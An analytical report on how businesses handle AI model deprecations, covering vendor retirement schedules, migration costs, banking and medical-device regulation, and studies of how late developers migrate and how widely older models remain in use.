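They also wrote 110 test questions based on customers' real workloads, graded from easy to hard. When a new model comes out, they run these questions, rewrite the prompts that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then run the full set of older tests. Tripathi and colleagues report that the first migration took a couple of months and that this method cuts the time to a couple of weeks. The company could not automate the whole process because someone still had to understand the data well enough to write sensible questions.

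The two companies' tasks probably explain much of the difference. Verint's product gives the model the relevant documents to answer from. Tursio's had relied on the model to infer unstated rules about a database, and that kind of behavior changes between versions. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) at IBM Japan expected a change of model to require as much prompt work as a new application. That fits Tursio's first migration better than Verint's, so it seems too pessimistic as a general rule.

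Badagi and colleagues recommend testing the new model with the old prompts before changing the prompts. If a team changes both at once and something goes wrong, it can't easily tell which change caused it.

### Regulated businesses

Some businesses must also show that they have checked a model before relying on it. Firms in finance, healthcare and insurance may need to establish later which model version and prompt produced a given answer, as Badagi and colleagues note, and pinning makes that much easier.

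The main guidance for banks in the United States dates from April 2026, when three regulators replaced guidance from 2011. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, even if it bought the model from a vendor. Validation means checking that the model performs as expected and finding its limits. When the bank validates the model again depends on several things, including how often and how much the model changes, and a new version doesn't automatically require a full validation. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

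More importantly for users of language models, the guidance does not cover those models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that generative AI and AI agents are too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance applies to a statistical model that scores loan applications, for example, but not to a chatbot that answers customers.

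Bank examiners have nonetheless begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI. (The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following an executive order.) In it, the OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may call for stronger controls and more independent validation. An agent that can make payments would therefore deserve more scrutiny than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so it can't by itself oblige a bank to revalidate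 whenever a vendor releases a new version. That decision rests largely with the bank's own policies, and a cautious bank may well revalidate every time.

American medical-device law is clearer about when a change needs review. A manufacturer that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness must make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can also approve a plan for specific changes in advance, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. A company that built a device on a vendor's language model would have to decide whether each new version required a new submission, so it could hardly use an alias that the vendor was free to point to a different version.

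These businesses may be using an old version only because it is the last one somebody approved. The need for approval makes it harder to switch, but it isn't evidence of whether the staff would like a better model.

### What a migration costs in money

Published accounts of migrations describe the work in much more detail than its price. *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) lists the main expenses: retesting prompts, retraining models on company data, updating connected software, rewriting manuals and teaching staff how the new model behaves. Ashish Nadkarni of the market research firm IDC told Eddy that the later, everyday costs often exceed the initial effort, and guessed that AI would make updating business software "10 times harder". None of these statements includes a dollar figure.

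Tursio reports how long the migration took but not how many people worked on it, and Verint gives no total for either. Both companies describe their own methods. IBM and Thoughtworks, the consultancy where Badagi and colleagues work, sell help with this kind of project, so they have some interest in making it sound difficult.

As a rough estimate, if two engineers who each cost $15,000 a month spend two months on a migration, it costs $60,000. A better method that cut the work to two weeks would reduce that to about $14,000. A company with a dozen products on the same model might pay several times as much, although it could reuse some of the testing. Verint, which has more than a dozen products that use language models, says it has had to migrate roughly every 12 months.

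### Whether automation is making migration cheap

Someone could object that this is temporary. Software can run thousands of tests overnight, and AI coding agents can rewrite prompts and fix code. If migration soon costs almost nothing, businesses will have little reason to stay on old versions.

The objection is partly right. Running tests is already cheap. Xu and Wu's 45,000 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol used about 73 million tokens, which would cost less than $1,500 at an assumed average price of $20 per million. Few businesses would need to test that thoroughly. Tursio cut its migration time from months to weeks without using AI to rewrite failed prompts, which it planned to do next.

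The evidence on automatic rewriting is less encouraging. Ueno and colleagues, using methods that are now about two years out of date, found that automatically written prompts were not significantly better than human ones. Verint's more recent attempts also brought no clear gain, but its original prompt already worked well, so there was less to fix. Neither company tested a coding agent that could run the tests, study the failures and revise the whole application on its own. Current agents may well do much better than a prompt optimizer.

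Other costs will probably fall more slowly. An agent can make an application pass its tests, but someone has to decide what the tests should require. Verint's assessors disagreed about whether an answer was complete if it omitted a detail nobody had asked for, and had to agree on rules as they went along. A company must also check where a new model will process its customers' data, and a bank may want an independent review. Automation can help with the paperwork, but people will probably remain responsible for the decision for some time.

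Cheaper migration would give businesses less reason to stay on old versions, so they would also lose more from a pause in new releases. The customer-service firm from the earlier example faced a migration cost of $60,000, wanted a $40,000 margin for risk and waited for the fourth release. If migration cost $14,000 instead, the firm would move after the second. If releases came every four months and a pause began when the firm was one release behind, it would miss its next upgrade after four months instead of a year.

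## How long a pinned version lasts, and what happens when it is withdrawn

A customer who finds migration expensive can delay it only until the vendor withdraws the old version. OpenAI and Anthropic have usually withdrawn their general-purpose models one to two and a half years after release, with two to six months' warning.

### The vendors' rules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws generally available models, the ordinary releases it offers for business use. Image generators and specialized variants, such as models tuned for coding, get at least three months. Preview models, which customers can try before a final release, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

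OpenAI can also change its rules on notice. The rules on its website in August 2026 did not list image generators among the models that get three months' notice, and in June the company had given its older image models six months. In November, less than seven months after releasing gpt-image-2, it gave that model three months' notice.

Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It sometimes gave more in the past (users of Claude 3 Opus had 189 days in 2025), but all five of its notices in 2026 ran for 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which is a year after the model's release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will therefore run until at least 9 November 2027.

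Google publishes the earliest possible retirement dates for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, as Kim explains in *When the Model Retires* (2026). It sets the exact date later and sometimes moves it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was due to end on 31 March 2026 but lasted until 1 June. Google may also redirect requests for a retired model instead of refusing them. From 1 December 2026, it redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the Flash-Lite price, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of retirement dates.

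Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud on a different timetable. It sets each model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and closes the model to new customers after 12 months. It sends a reminder at least 60 days before retirement and grants no extensions. It then moves standard deployments to a replacement model unless the customer has turned this off. In March 2026, it switched standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. A customer that misses the deadline may therefore find its application still running, but on a model it has not tested.

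The same version can be withdrawn months earlier or later depending on where the customer buys it. The Azure dates below come from Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026.

| Version | Ends in OpenAI's API | Ends on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned by the customer | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
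| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

Microsoft says Azure's separate cloud for US government agencies will keep the ordinary GPT-4.1 until October 2027, a year longer than its commercial cloud. On the June schedule, the newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each last about 12 months on Azure instead of 18.

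Retirement dates for Claude models also depend on the platform. Anthropic's dates apply on its own API and on Microsoft's platform, while Amazon sets its own for Bedrock. The dates Microsoft publishes can still differ from Anthropic's. Microsoft's June schedule gave 19 October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic retired the model on 5 August.

Microsoft's policy is to wait until 90 to 120 days before a model retires to name its replacement, in case a better one appears. In practice it often hasn't named one by then. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* found a replacement listed for only nine of the 29 models due to retire in the eight weeks after 6 December. Fifteen of the 29 were generally available, so at least six of those had no listed replacement.

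### Lifetimes from release to retirement

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough dates to work out how long a pinned version lasts. In the table, each lifetime starts from the date in the snapshot's name, which is usually the release date or slightly earlier.

| Version | Date in its name | Retirement | Lifetime (months) | Notice (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 | 184 |
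| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | 114 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 61 |
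| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 | 182 |

Kim cites trackers reporting that lifetimes have fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. Lifetimes do seem to have fallen, but the new range is too low for general-purpose models, since every recent one in the table lasted at least a year. The recent figures may also be biased downwards, because a 2025 model that lasts three years won't have a retirement date yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest possible retirement date in October 2026 and is still running. Some specialized models, however, last less than ten months.

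Few customers get a version's whole lifetime, because they adopt it some time after its release. When OpenAI retired a 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026, it recommended moving to GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. A customer who had moved when the notice came out, the previous September, would have got 14 or 15 months from the replacement, while one who waited until the last day would have got eight or nine. In an extreme case, Microsoft's June schedule suggested that users of GPT-4o mini, which was due to end on 1 October, move to GPT-4.1 mini, which was due to end on 14 October.

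Short lifetimes also make voluntary upgrades less attractive. The customer-service firm in the earlier example would pay $60,000 to migrate to a version worth an extra $5,000 a month, so it would break even after 12 months. If it could use the new version for only eight months, it would lose $20,000.

### The January 2027 shutdown

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down five popular snapshots on 14 January 2027: two of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Under the six-month rule, the earliest shutdown date would have been 14 April. On 30 October a developer complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", but nobody replied.

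The complaint seems to be right. OpenAI's rule allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for this one. These models also don't look like specialized variants. OpenAI's examples of those are chat, coding and research versions, and in June it gave GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano the full six months.

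OpenAI does not seem to have given earlier notice. Its list of deprecations in early August did not include any of the five snapshots. The April 2026 announcement had covered only related models, GPT-4.1 nano and the first GPT-4o snapshot. In July a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* listed the models that would remain after all the announced shutdowns, and the list included all five. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said nothing was changing in the API "at this time". OpenAI may have emailed some customers before October, but anyone relying on its published list had three months' notice.

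A well-organized team can migrate in three months. Tursio's first migration took about two, so a similar company could finish in time if it started at once, although the last weeks of the period fall over Christmas and New Year. Small organizations are more at risk. Digital Matters warns that a website plug-in or chatbot set up in 2024 may still call GPT-4o mini, with the model's name stored in a settings page that nobody has opened since.

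GPT-6 Luna is the recommended replacement for all five. It costs less per token than any of them, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow answers, raise the total bill and break older plug-in code.

Customers who fine-tuned these models will lose their tuned versions on the same day, and they cannot repeat the training on another OpenAI base model. OpenAI has also brought forward the cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January to 15 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

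### How late developers migrate

Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, studied what software projects do when a vendor retires the model they use. The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They save changes there as commits, usually with a short message describing the change. Kim searched for messages that combined the name of a retired model or service with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, dating from 2024 to September 2026.

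Kim then matched the commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A commit counted only if its message named the withdrawn model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim discarded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement and those that moved a project to the old model. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that vendors had already shut down.

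Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed closely on most questions, and judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. Many of the rest just updated a list of models or mentioned a model in passing. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so the raw data overstated the share of migrations made before the shutdown date. In the raw data, 72% of migrations came after that date. Kim's corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

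The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Among the late ones, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

The evidence doesn't fully support Kim's claim that these late migrations happened after the application had started failing. The two readers classed 40% of genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product, 14% as tidying up lists, and 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned. Some projects in that last group may have been idle, or may have stopped calling the model before it disappeared. If the sample is representative, about a third of all migrations were repairs after a shutdown (0.40 × 0.82 ≈ 0.33).

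#### Does longer notice help?

Kim estimates, after correction, that 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. Anthropic also gave the shortest notice. The table shows the uncorrected shares for some individual retirements.

| What the vendor retired | Notice (days) | Matched commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
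| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

Kim estimates that giving about 2.7 times as much notice cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. If 89% of projects are late with 60 days' notice, this implies that about 64% would be late with 180 days' notice and 41% with a year's.

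I would be cautious about basing a policy on that estimate, because so much of it rests on one case. The Assistants API was a service for building chatbots, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which probably pushed people to plan. Its share of late migrations was 14%, far below the 41% that the general relationship predicts. The other retirements in the table show little pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice of the four Claude models and the highest share of late migrations, and three OpenAI previews with six to eight months' notice had late shares ranging from 59% to 97%. Longer notice probably helps, but six months clearly doesn't get most of these projects to move in time.

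A shutdown date that the vendor may move seems to have a different effect. In the first week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week before the shutdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such spike. Developers moved off it at a steady rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July 2026, both before and after the actual shutdown. Kim couldn't tell whether Google had phased the model out gradually or these projects relied on it less.

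#### What broke and what it took to fix

The readers found breakage in 63% of genuine late migrations from Anthropic's models, 29% of those from Google's and 19% of those from OpenAI's. Usually the request returned an error and the feature stopped working. In about 8% of genuine migrations the failure was silent, because the program caught the error and carried on. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds told every user that the dog was a golden retriever.

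Sometimes changing the model's name didn't help because the new model didn't support an old setting. Pinning to a dated snapshot was given as the immediate cause in only 6 of 118 messages, although the readers agreed less on this question than on the others.

The amount of new code depended on the type of application:

| Type of application | Commits | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
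|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Changing six lines takes little work, but a careful migration may take much more. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite, so most of these projects changed the model's name without checking systematically whether the answers had got worse. AI tools did some of the coding, since 43% of the matched commits credited an AI assistant as co-author.

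Developers who lost a model rarely switched to a competitor. Of 2,236 commits that named the new model, 8% switched to another vendor, and 16% added a second vendor while keeping the first. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave their vendor than the others.

#### Limits of the evidence

These projects are all public, and many public GitHub projects are hobbies or demonstrations with no paying users, whereas a company whose phone line stops working finds out the same morning. Kim found that projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a "like", were about as late as those with none. But stars measure programmers' interest and are a poor guide to how many customers rely on a service.

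The method also leaves out projects that moved to a better model as soon as one came out, months before any retirement notice, because they fall outside Kim's time window. The 82% therefore describes projects that were still using the old model around the time the vendor announced its retirement. Projects that never migrated, or whose messages didn't name the model, are missing too.

### Neglect and attachment

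Late migration is more likely due to inattention or an unused application than to loyalty to the old model. A business that valued the old model would watch its retirement date closely, have a replacement ready and switch on the last possible day. Switching 39 days after shutdown means going 39 days without either model.

Kim also found that some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. An email notice is useless if it goes to a contractor who opened the account and has since left. Among 85 projects in Kim's study that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and the same share were late afterwards, though the typical delay fell from 45 days to 22. VentureBeat reported that many developers were surprised in June 2025 when OpenAI reminded them that it was about to withdraw GPT-4.5 preview, although the company had announced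 the date in April.

Waiting until shortly before the deadline is more sensible. In August 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol to customers who had to leave GPT-5 by December, but by the autumn it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers who waited could go straight to the newer model, without first testing one that OpenAI would soon stop recommending.

Late migration is therefore weak evidence that customers are satisfied with old models. At most, it suggests that some projects don't depend much even on the capability they have, since they can go without it for weeks. The choice of replacement isn't very informative either. Around 70% of the migrations that named a new model stayed with the same vendor, usually moving to the successor it recommended, so many developers may have just accepted the default.

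### What developers ask for when they complain

Developers who care about an old model often post on the OpenAI Developer Forum. Their complaints show what they value, but not how many customers agree, because customers who are happy with the replacement have little reason to post.

Some want more time. The complaint about January's shutdown is one example. After the mass notice of April 2026, which covered more than two dozen models, another developer argued that embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, should always get a year. (OpenAI had listed one of these by mistake.)

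In more of the threads, users ask for identical behavior. In November, one user asked OpenAI in a thread title to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". A game developer feared that losing gpt-image-1 would change the look of a whole project, and that thread drew 21 replies. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer reported that newer models refused more requests and structured their answers less predictably, though another user disputed the post.

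Losing a model is worse for customers who fine-tuned it, because they have already paid to shape its behavior. After the April notice, one developer with fine-tuned models threatened to move to Mistral or a Chinese model. Kim's 8% figure suggests that few carry out such threats.

Other developers need a feature the replacement lacks. Some have looked for a substitute for GPT-5 mini that can process images, or for a way to keep getting transcripts that label each speaker. OpenAI offered no replacement for its Sora 2 video models, and someone started a thread asking the company to publish the models' weights before the shutdown.

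Price comes up less than I expected. One user asked which models would be free after 11 December. But in *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest*, a developer offered to pay more to keep the old model until an equivalent existed.

Users of speech products may ask to keep a familiar voice. The title of one thread about the text-to-speech models tts-1 and tts-1-hd includes the phrase "familiar voices matter". Listeners can notice a new voice immediately, even if the words are the same. One developer, who was about to lose a different speech model and considered its successor broken, decided to switch to another company's product.

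Many people post on the forum only to get clear information. In its list of threads, they ask whether a retirement notice covers one snapshot or the whole model family, and whether Azure's date differs from OpenAI's. In June 2026 a developer asked OpenAI to make retirement dates readable by software, and OpenAI now does this.

Most of these developers want to keep a capability they already depend on, often one model's particular habits. They may still want improvements. *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT* asks for the older model's manner along with better data analysis and more reliable use of tools. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a developer compared the withdrawal to Fender taking away a vintage guitar because a new one had scored better on benchmarks. Google's customers make similar appeals. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* asks the company to keep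 Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying it has no substitute.

### The protest over GPT-4o in ChatGPT

The best-known protest against a retirement came mainly from consumers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users missed the older model's warmth and its help with creative writing, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted at the time that the model had remained available through the API.

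OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, adding that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "plenty of notice". The #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

Customers on ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots for a little longer, until 3 April, according to OpenAI.

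## How much business use stays on older models

Estimates of how much business use stays on older models vary widely, partly because they count different things. The four usual measures are the share of organizations that use a model and the model's share of requests, tokens and spending.

### Four measures, four answers

Suppose eight firms out of ten use an old model to sort emails, and five of the ten run coding agents on a new one. An email takes 500 tokens and a coding request takes 20,000. The old model costs $1 per million tokens and the new one $5.

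| Measure | Old model | New model | Old model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using it | 8 | 5 | 80% of the ten firms |
| Requests per month | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| Tokens per month | 450 million | 2 billion | 18% |
| Spending per month | $450 | $10,000 | 4% |

Measures of real usage diverge in similar ways. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers can reach many companies' models, and its *AI model leaderboards* rank the models separately on all four measures. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers more than 200,000 teams, gives one reason why the rankings differ. In April 2026, requests in which the model called a tool, for example to run code or query a database, made up 22% of all requests but 59% of tokens. Price differences widen the gap between the rankings. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August open-weight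 models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14% of estimated spending.

None of these measures shows what a business would lose without the model. A dental practice might pay $50 a month for the model that answers its phone and lose thousands if the model stopped working.

### Old models that businesses keep

Datadog sells software for monitoring other software, including applications that call AI models. Its *State of AI Engineering* uses records from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, 22% of these customers were still using GPT-4o, nearly two years after its release, and it was the most common model in the request records Datadog examined. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about six months old, was at 19%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had reached 17% in its first month.

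Businesses seem to add new models faster than they drop old ones. More than 70% of the organizations in Datadog's data used at least three models. GPT-4o's share of organizations was 22% and falling. Datadog doesn't mention a minimum amount of use, so that share may include a company that runs one forgotten script on GPT-4o and everything else on GPT-5.4. Datadog also hand-picked seven popular models, so its figures don't give a total for all old models. Its customers use cloud services more than most companies do, and it sells tools for managing the build-up of models it describes.

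More recent figures also show older models in use, though less widely. In mid-November 2026, 10.2% of teams on Vercel's gateway used Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 months after its release, while 15.4% used the newer Haiku 5.5.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. The rate could be higher among companies with established systems, since some of the others may have had no system old enough to need a new model. Of those that had made a swap, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering.

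Old open-weight models are a useful comparison because their developers can't withdraw them, although a hosting company can stop offering them. Li and colleagues counted requests through AI Ping, a mainly Chinese service that sends requests to competing hosts, in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, both about a year old by the end of that quarter, together received 32% of requests among the models shown, compared with about 25% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B also remained popular after Alibaba released later Qwen models.

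Most of this doesn't show that customers were stuck. V3.2 was new that autumn, and a single total for the quarter doesn't show whether it had overtaken the older models by December. That is one reason Li and colleagues wanted data over time before blaming inertia. Several of them work for the company that runs AI Ping, and the company benefits if customers see a reason to route requests among many hosts.

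### Why so few ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o

Two months before Datadog's March figures, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. The two figures aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that businesses are hundreds of times more attached to old models than consumers are.

ChatGPT and the API differ mainly in their defaults. In ChatGPT, OpenAI moves everyone to a new default model, and a user who wants the old one has to select it. In the API, a pinned application stays on the old model. A customer who doesn't care which model they use will therefore end up on the new one in ChatGPT and the old one in the API.

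Most ChatGPT users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI also counted people on a given day, whereas Datadog counted organizations. In Datadog's count, a company with 5,000 employees is a GPT-4o user if one of its applications calls the model.

### How quickly new models take over

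Vercel reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's tokens on its gateway in the model's first full month, even though older versions were still available. At about the same time, Datadog found slightly more organizations using Sonnet 4.5 than Sonnet 4.6. The two companies have different customers, which may explain part of the difference. But the same customers could also produce both results if a few heavy users switched quickly and many light users did not.

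Other releases spread even faster. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 76% of its family's tokens for June after barely two weeks on the market. Within four days, just before Anthropic had to suspend it, Claude Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, AI models in Vercel's data had a half-life of six weeks, and most traffic went to models less than two months old.

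A six-week half-life sounds as though half of all applications change models every six weeks. Growth can produce much of the same effect without anyone migrating. Token volume on the gateway rose 29% in June 2026 alone. If it kept growing at that rate, an application that never changed its model or its workload would see its share of traffic halve in about 12 weeks:

ln 2 / ln 1.29 ≈ 2.7 months

If the six-week figure refers to shares of traffic, growth at June's pace would explain about half of the decline. It also helps explain how a tenth of the gateway's teams could still be using Haiku 4.5 after 13 months, when a six-week half-life would have left the model with less than 1% of its original share of traffic.

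Gateway customers are probably quicker to switch than other businesses, since easy switching is a reason to use a gateway. Vercel, which sells a gateway service, says that for its largest customers, changing vendors is little more than a configuration change. In the survey Marshall reports, only 13% of the companies that had swapped a model described the work that way.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides a more independent view. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, collected daily usage figures for models on the OpenRouter marketplace from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three releases. Use of each new model jumped, then levelled off or grew more slowly within a few weeks.

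Of the three new models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly displaced an older one. When it came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival companies' models did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without any clear loss to the models Fradkin compared them with, so a large share of their use may have been new work. But in April, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code were still sending a substantial amount of work to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as well as to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek.

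Three releases are a small sample, and the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that attracted early users was free. OpenRouter's traffic also comes disproportionately from programming tools and apps for chatting with fictional characters.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, said in mid-2025 that developers switch to new models within weeks of release and pass up price cuts on older ones. PYMNTS quoted this account in *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think*.

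### Large companies run both

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. In production, 75% of Anthropic's customers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its newest models at the time, while 46% of OpenAI's customers used GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's older models remained in significant use, often because companies had adopted them early and they still "work well enough".

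The gap between 75% and 46% may reflect release dates more than differences between customers. When the survey came out, Sonnet 4.5 had been available for four months and GPT-5.2 for only seven weeks, which is a short time for large companies to reach 46%.

The percentages also don't measure how much work the new models did, and a company could run both new and old ones. The sample is small, as only about 44 of the 100 companies had Anthropic's models in production, so 75% would be about 33 companies. Wang and colleagues warn that the sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in adopting AI. They work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

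### Users who stay with one model for months

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study covering more than 100 trillion tokens, uses OpenRouter's records to follow the same users over time. It groups users into cohorts by the month in which they first used a particular model. A cohort's retention is the share of its members who are active in a later month. If 1,000 people first use a model in June and 400 of them use it in November, the cohort's retention in month five is 40%. A user who stops for two months and then returns counts as active again, so retention can rise as well as fall.

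Two cohorts had unusually high retention. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active in month five, as were about 40% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later cohorts of the same models left much faster. For comparison, Tunguz assumes in *The AI Colander* that ordinary software companies keep about 90% of their customers over five months.

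#### The "glass slipper"

Aubakirova and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing it to Cinderella's glass slipper. Some users have a job that no existing model can do, so they try each new model on it. When one works, they build their software and habits around it and have little reason to leave. People who start using the model later are mostly trying it out, and they soon move on.

If this is right, today's stable use results from past progress at the frontier. A company may be content with Claude Sonnet 4 only because Anthropic kept training new models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A halt to training would not affect that company, but it might disappoint one that needs work no current model can do, like the bookkeeping start-up described earlier.

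The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Aubakirova and colleagues could not read users' prompts, so they couldn't check whether earlier models had failed at the same jobs. The early cohorts may have contained more professionals with steady work, which is the problem Heckman's urns illustrate.

The argument is also somewhat circular. High retention counts as a sign that users found a model that suited them, and low retention as a sign that they didn't, so it's hard to imagine a retention curve that would contradict it. The same study also shows that a model can be heavily used without a loyal cohort, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was on OpenRouter. Some DeepSeek users left and later came back, perhaps after trying alternatives.

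Timing is probably a bigger problem. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, so the May cohort had no newer Sonnet for its first four months. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November, about two weeks before the data ended. The 40% figures therefore mostly describe users who stayed while the vendor had no newer model in the same line.

Later usage on Vercel's gateway suggests that many would have moved. In October 2025, the Sonnet family's tokens were spread across versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5. By January, most were on 4.5, according to Vercel. The gateway has different customers, and a few large ones could account for much of the shift. Still, the evidence fits loyalty to a family of models better than loyalty to the first version that solved a problem. Fradkin similarly observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Kim found that few developers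 changed vendors when they lost a model.

A better test would be to follow the May and June cohorts for a year after the newer models arrived and record which tasks stayed on the older ones. OpenRouter should at least be able to follow the cohorts.

The study is also a poor guide to large companies, since it doesn't cover enterprise use outside OpenRouter or models that companies run themselves. More than half of the open-weight model use in the study was for role-play and storytelling. OpenRouter handled over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. The study's authors work for OpenRouter and a16z.

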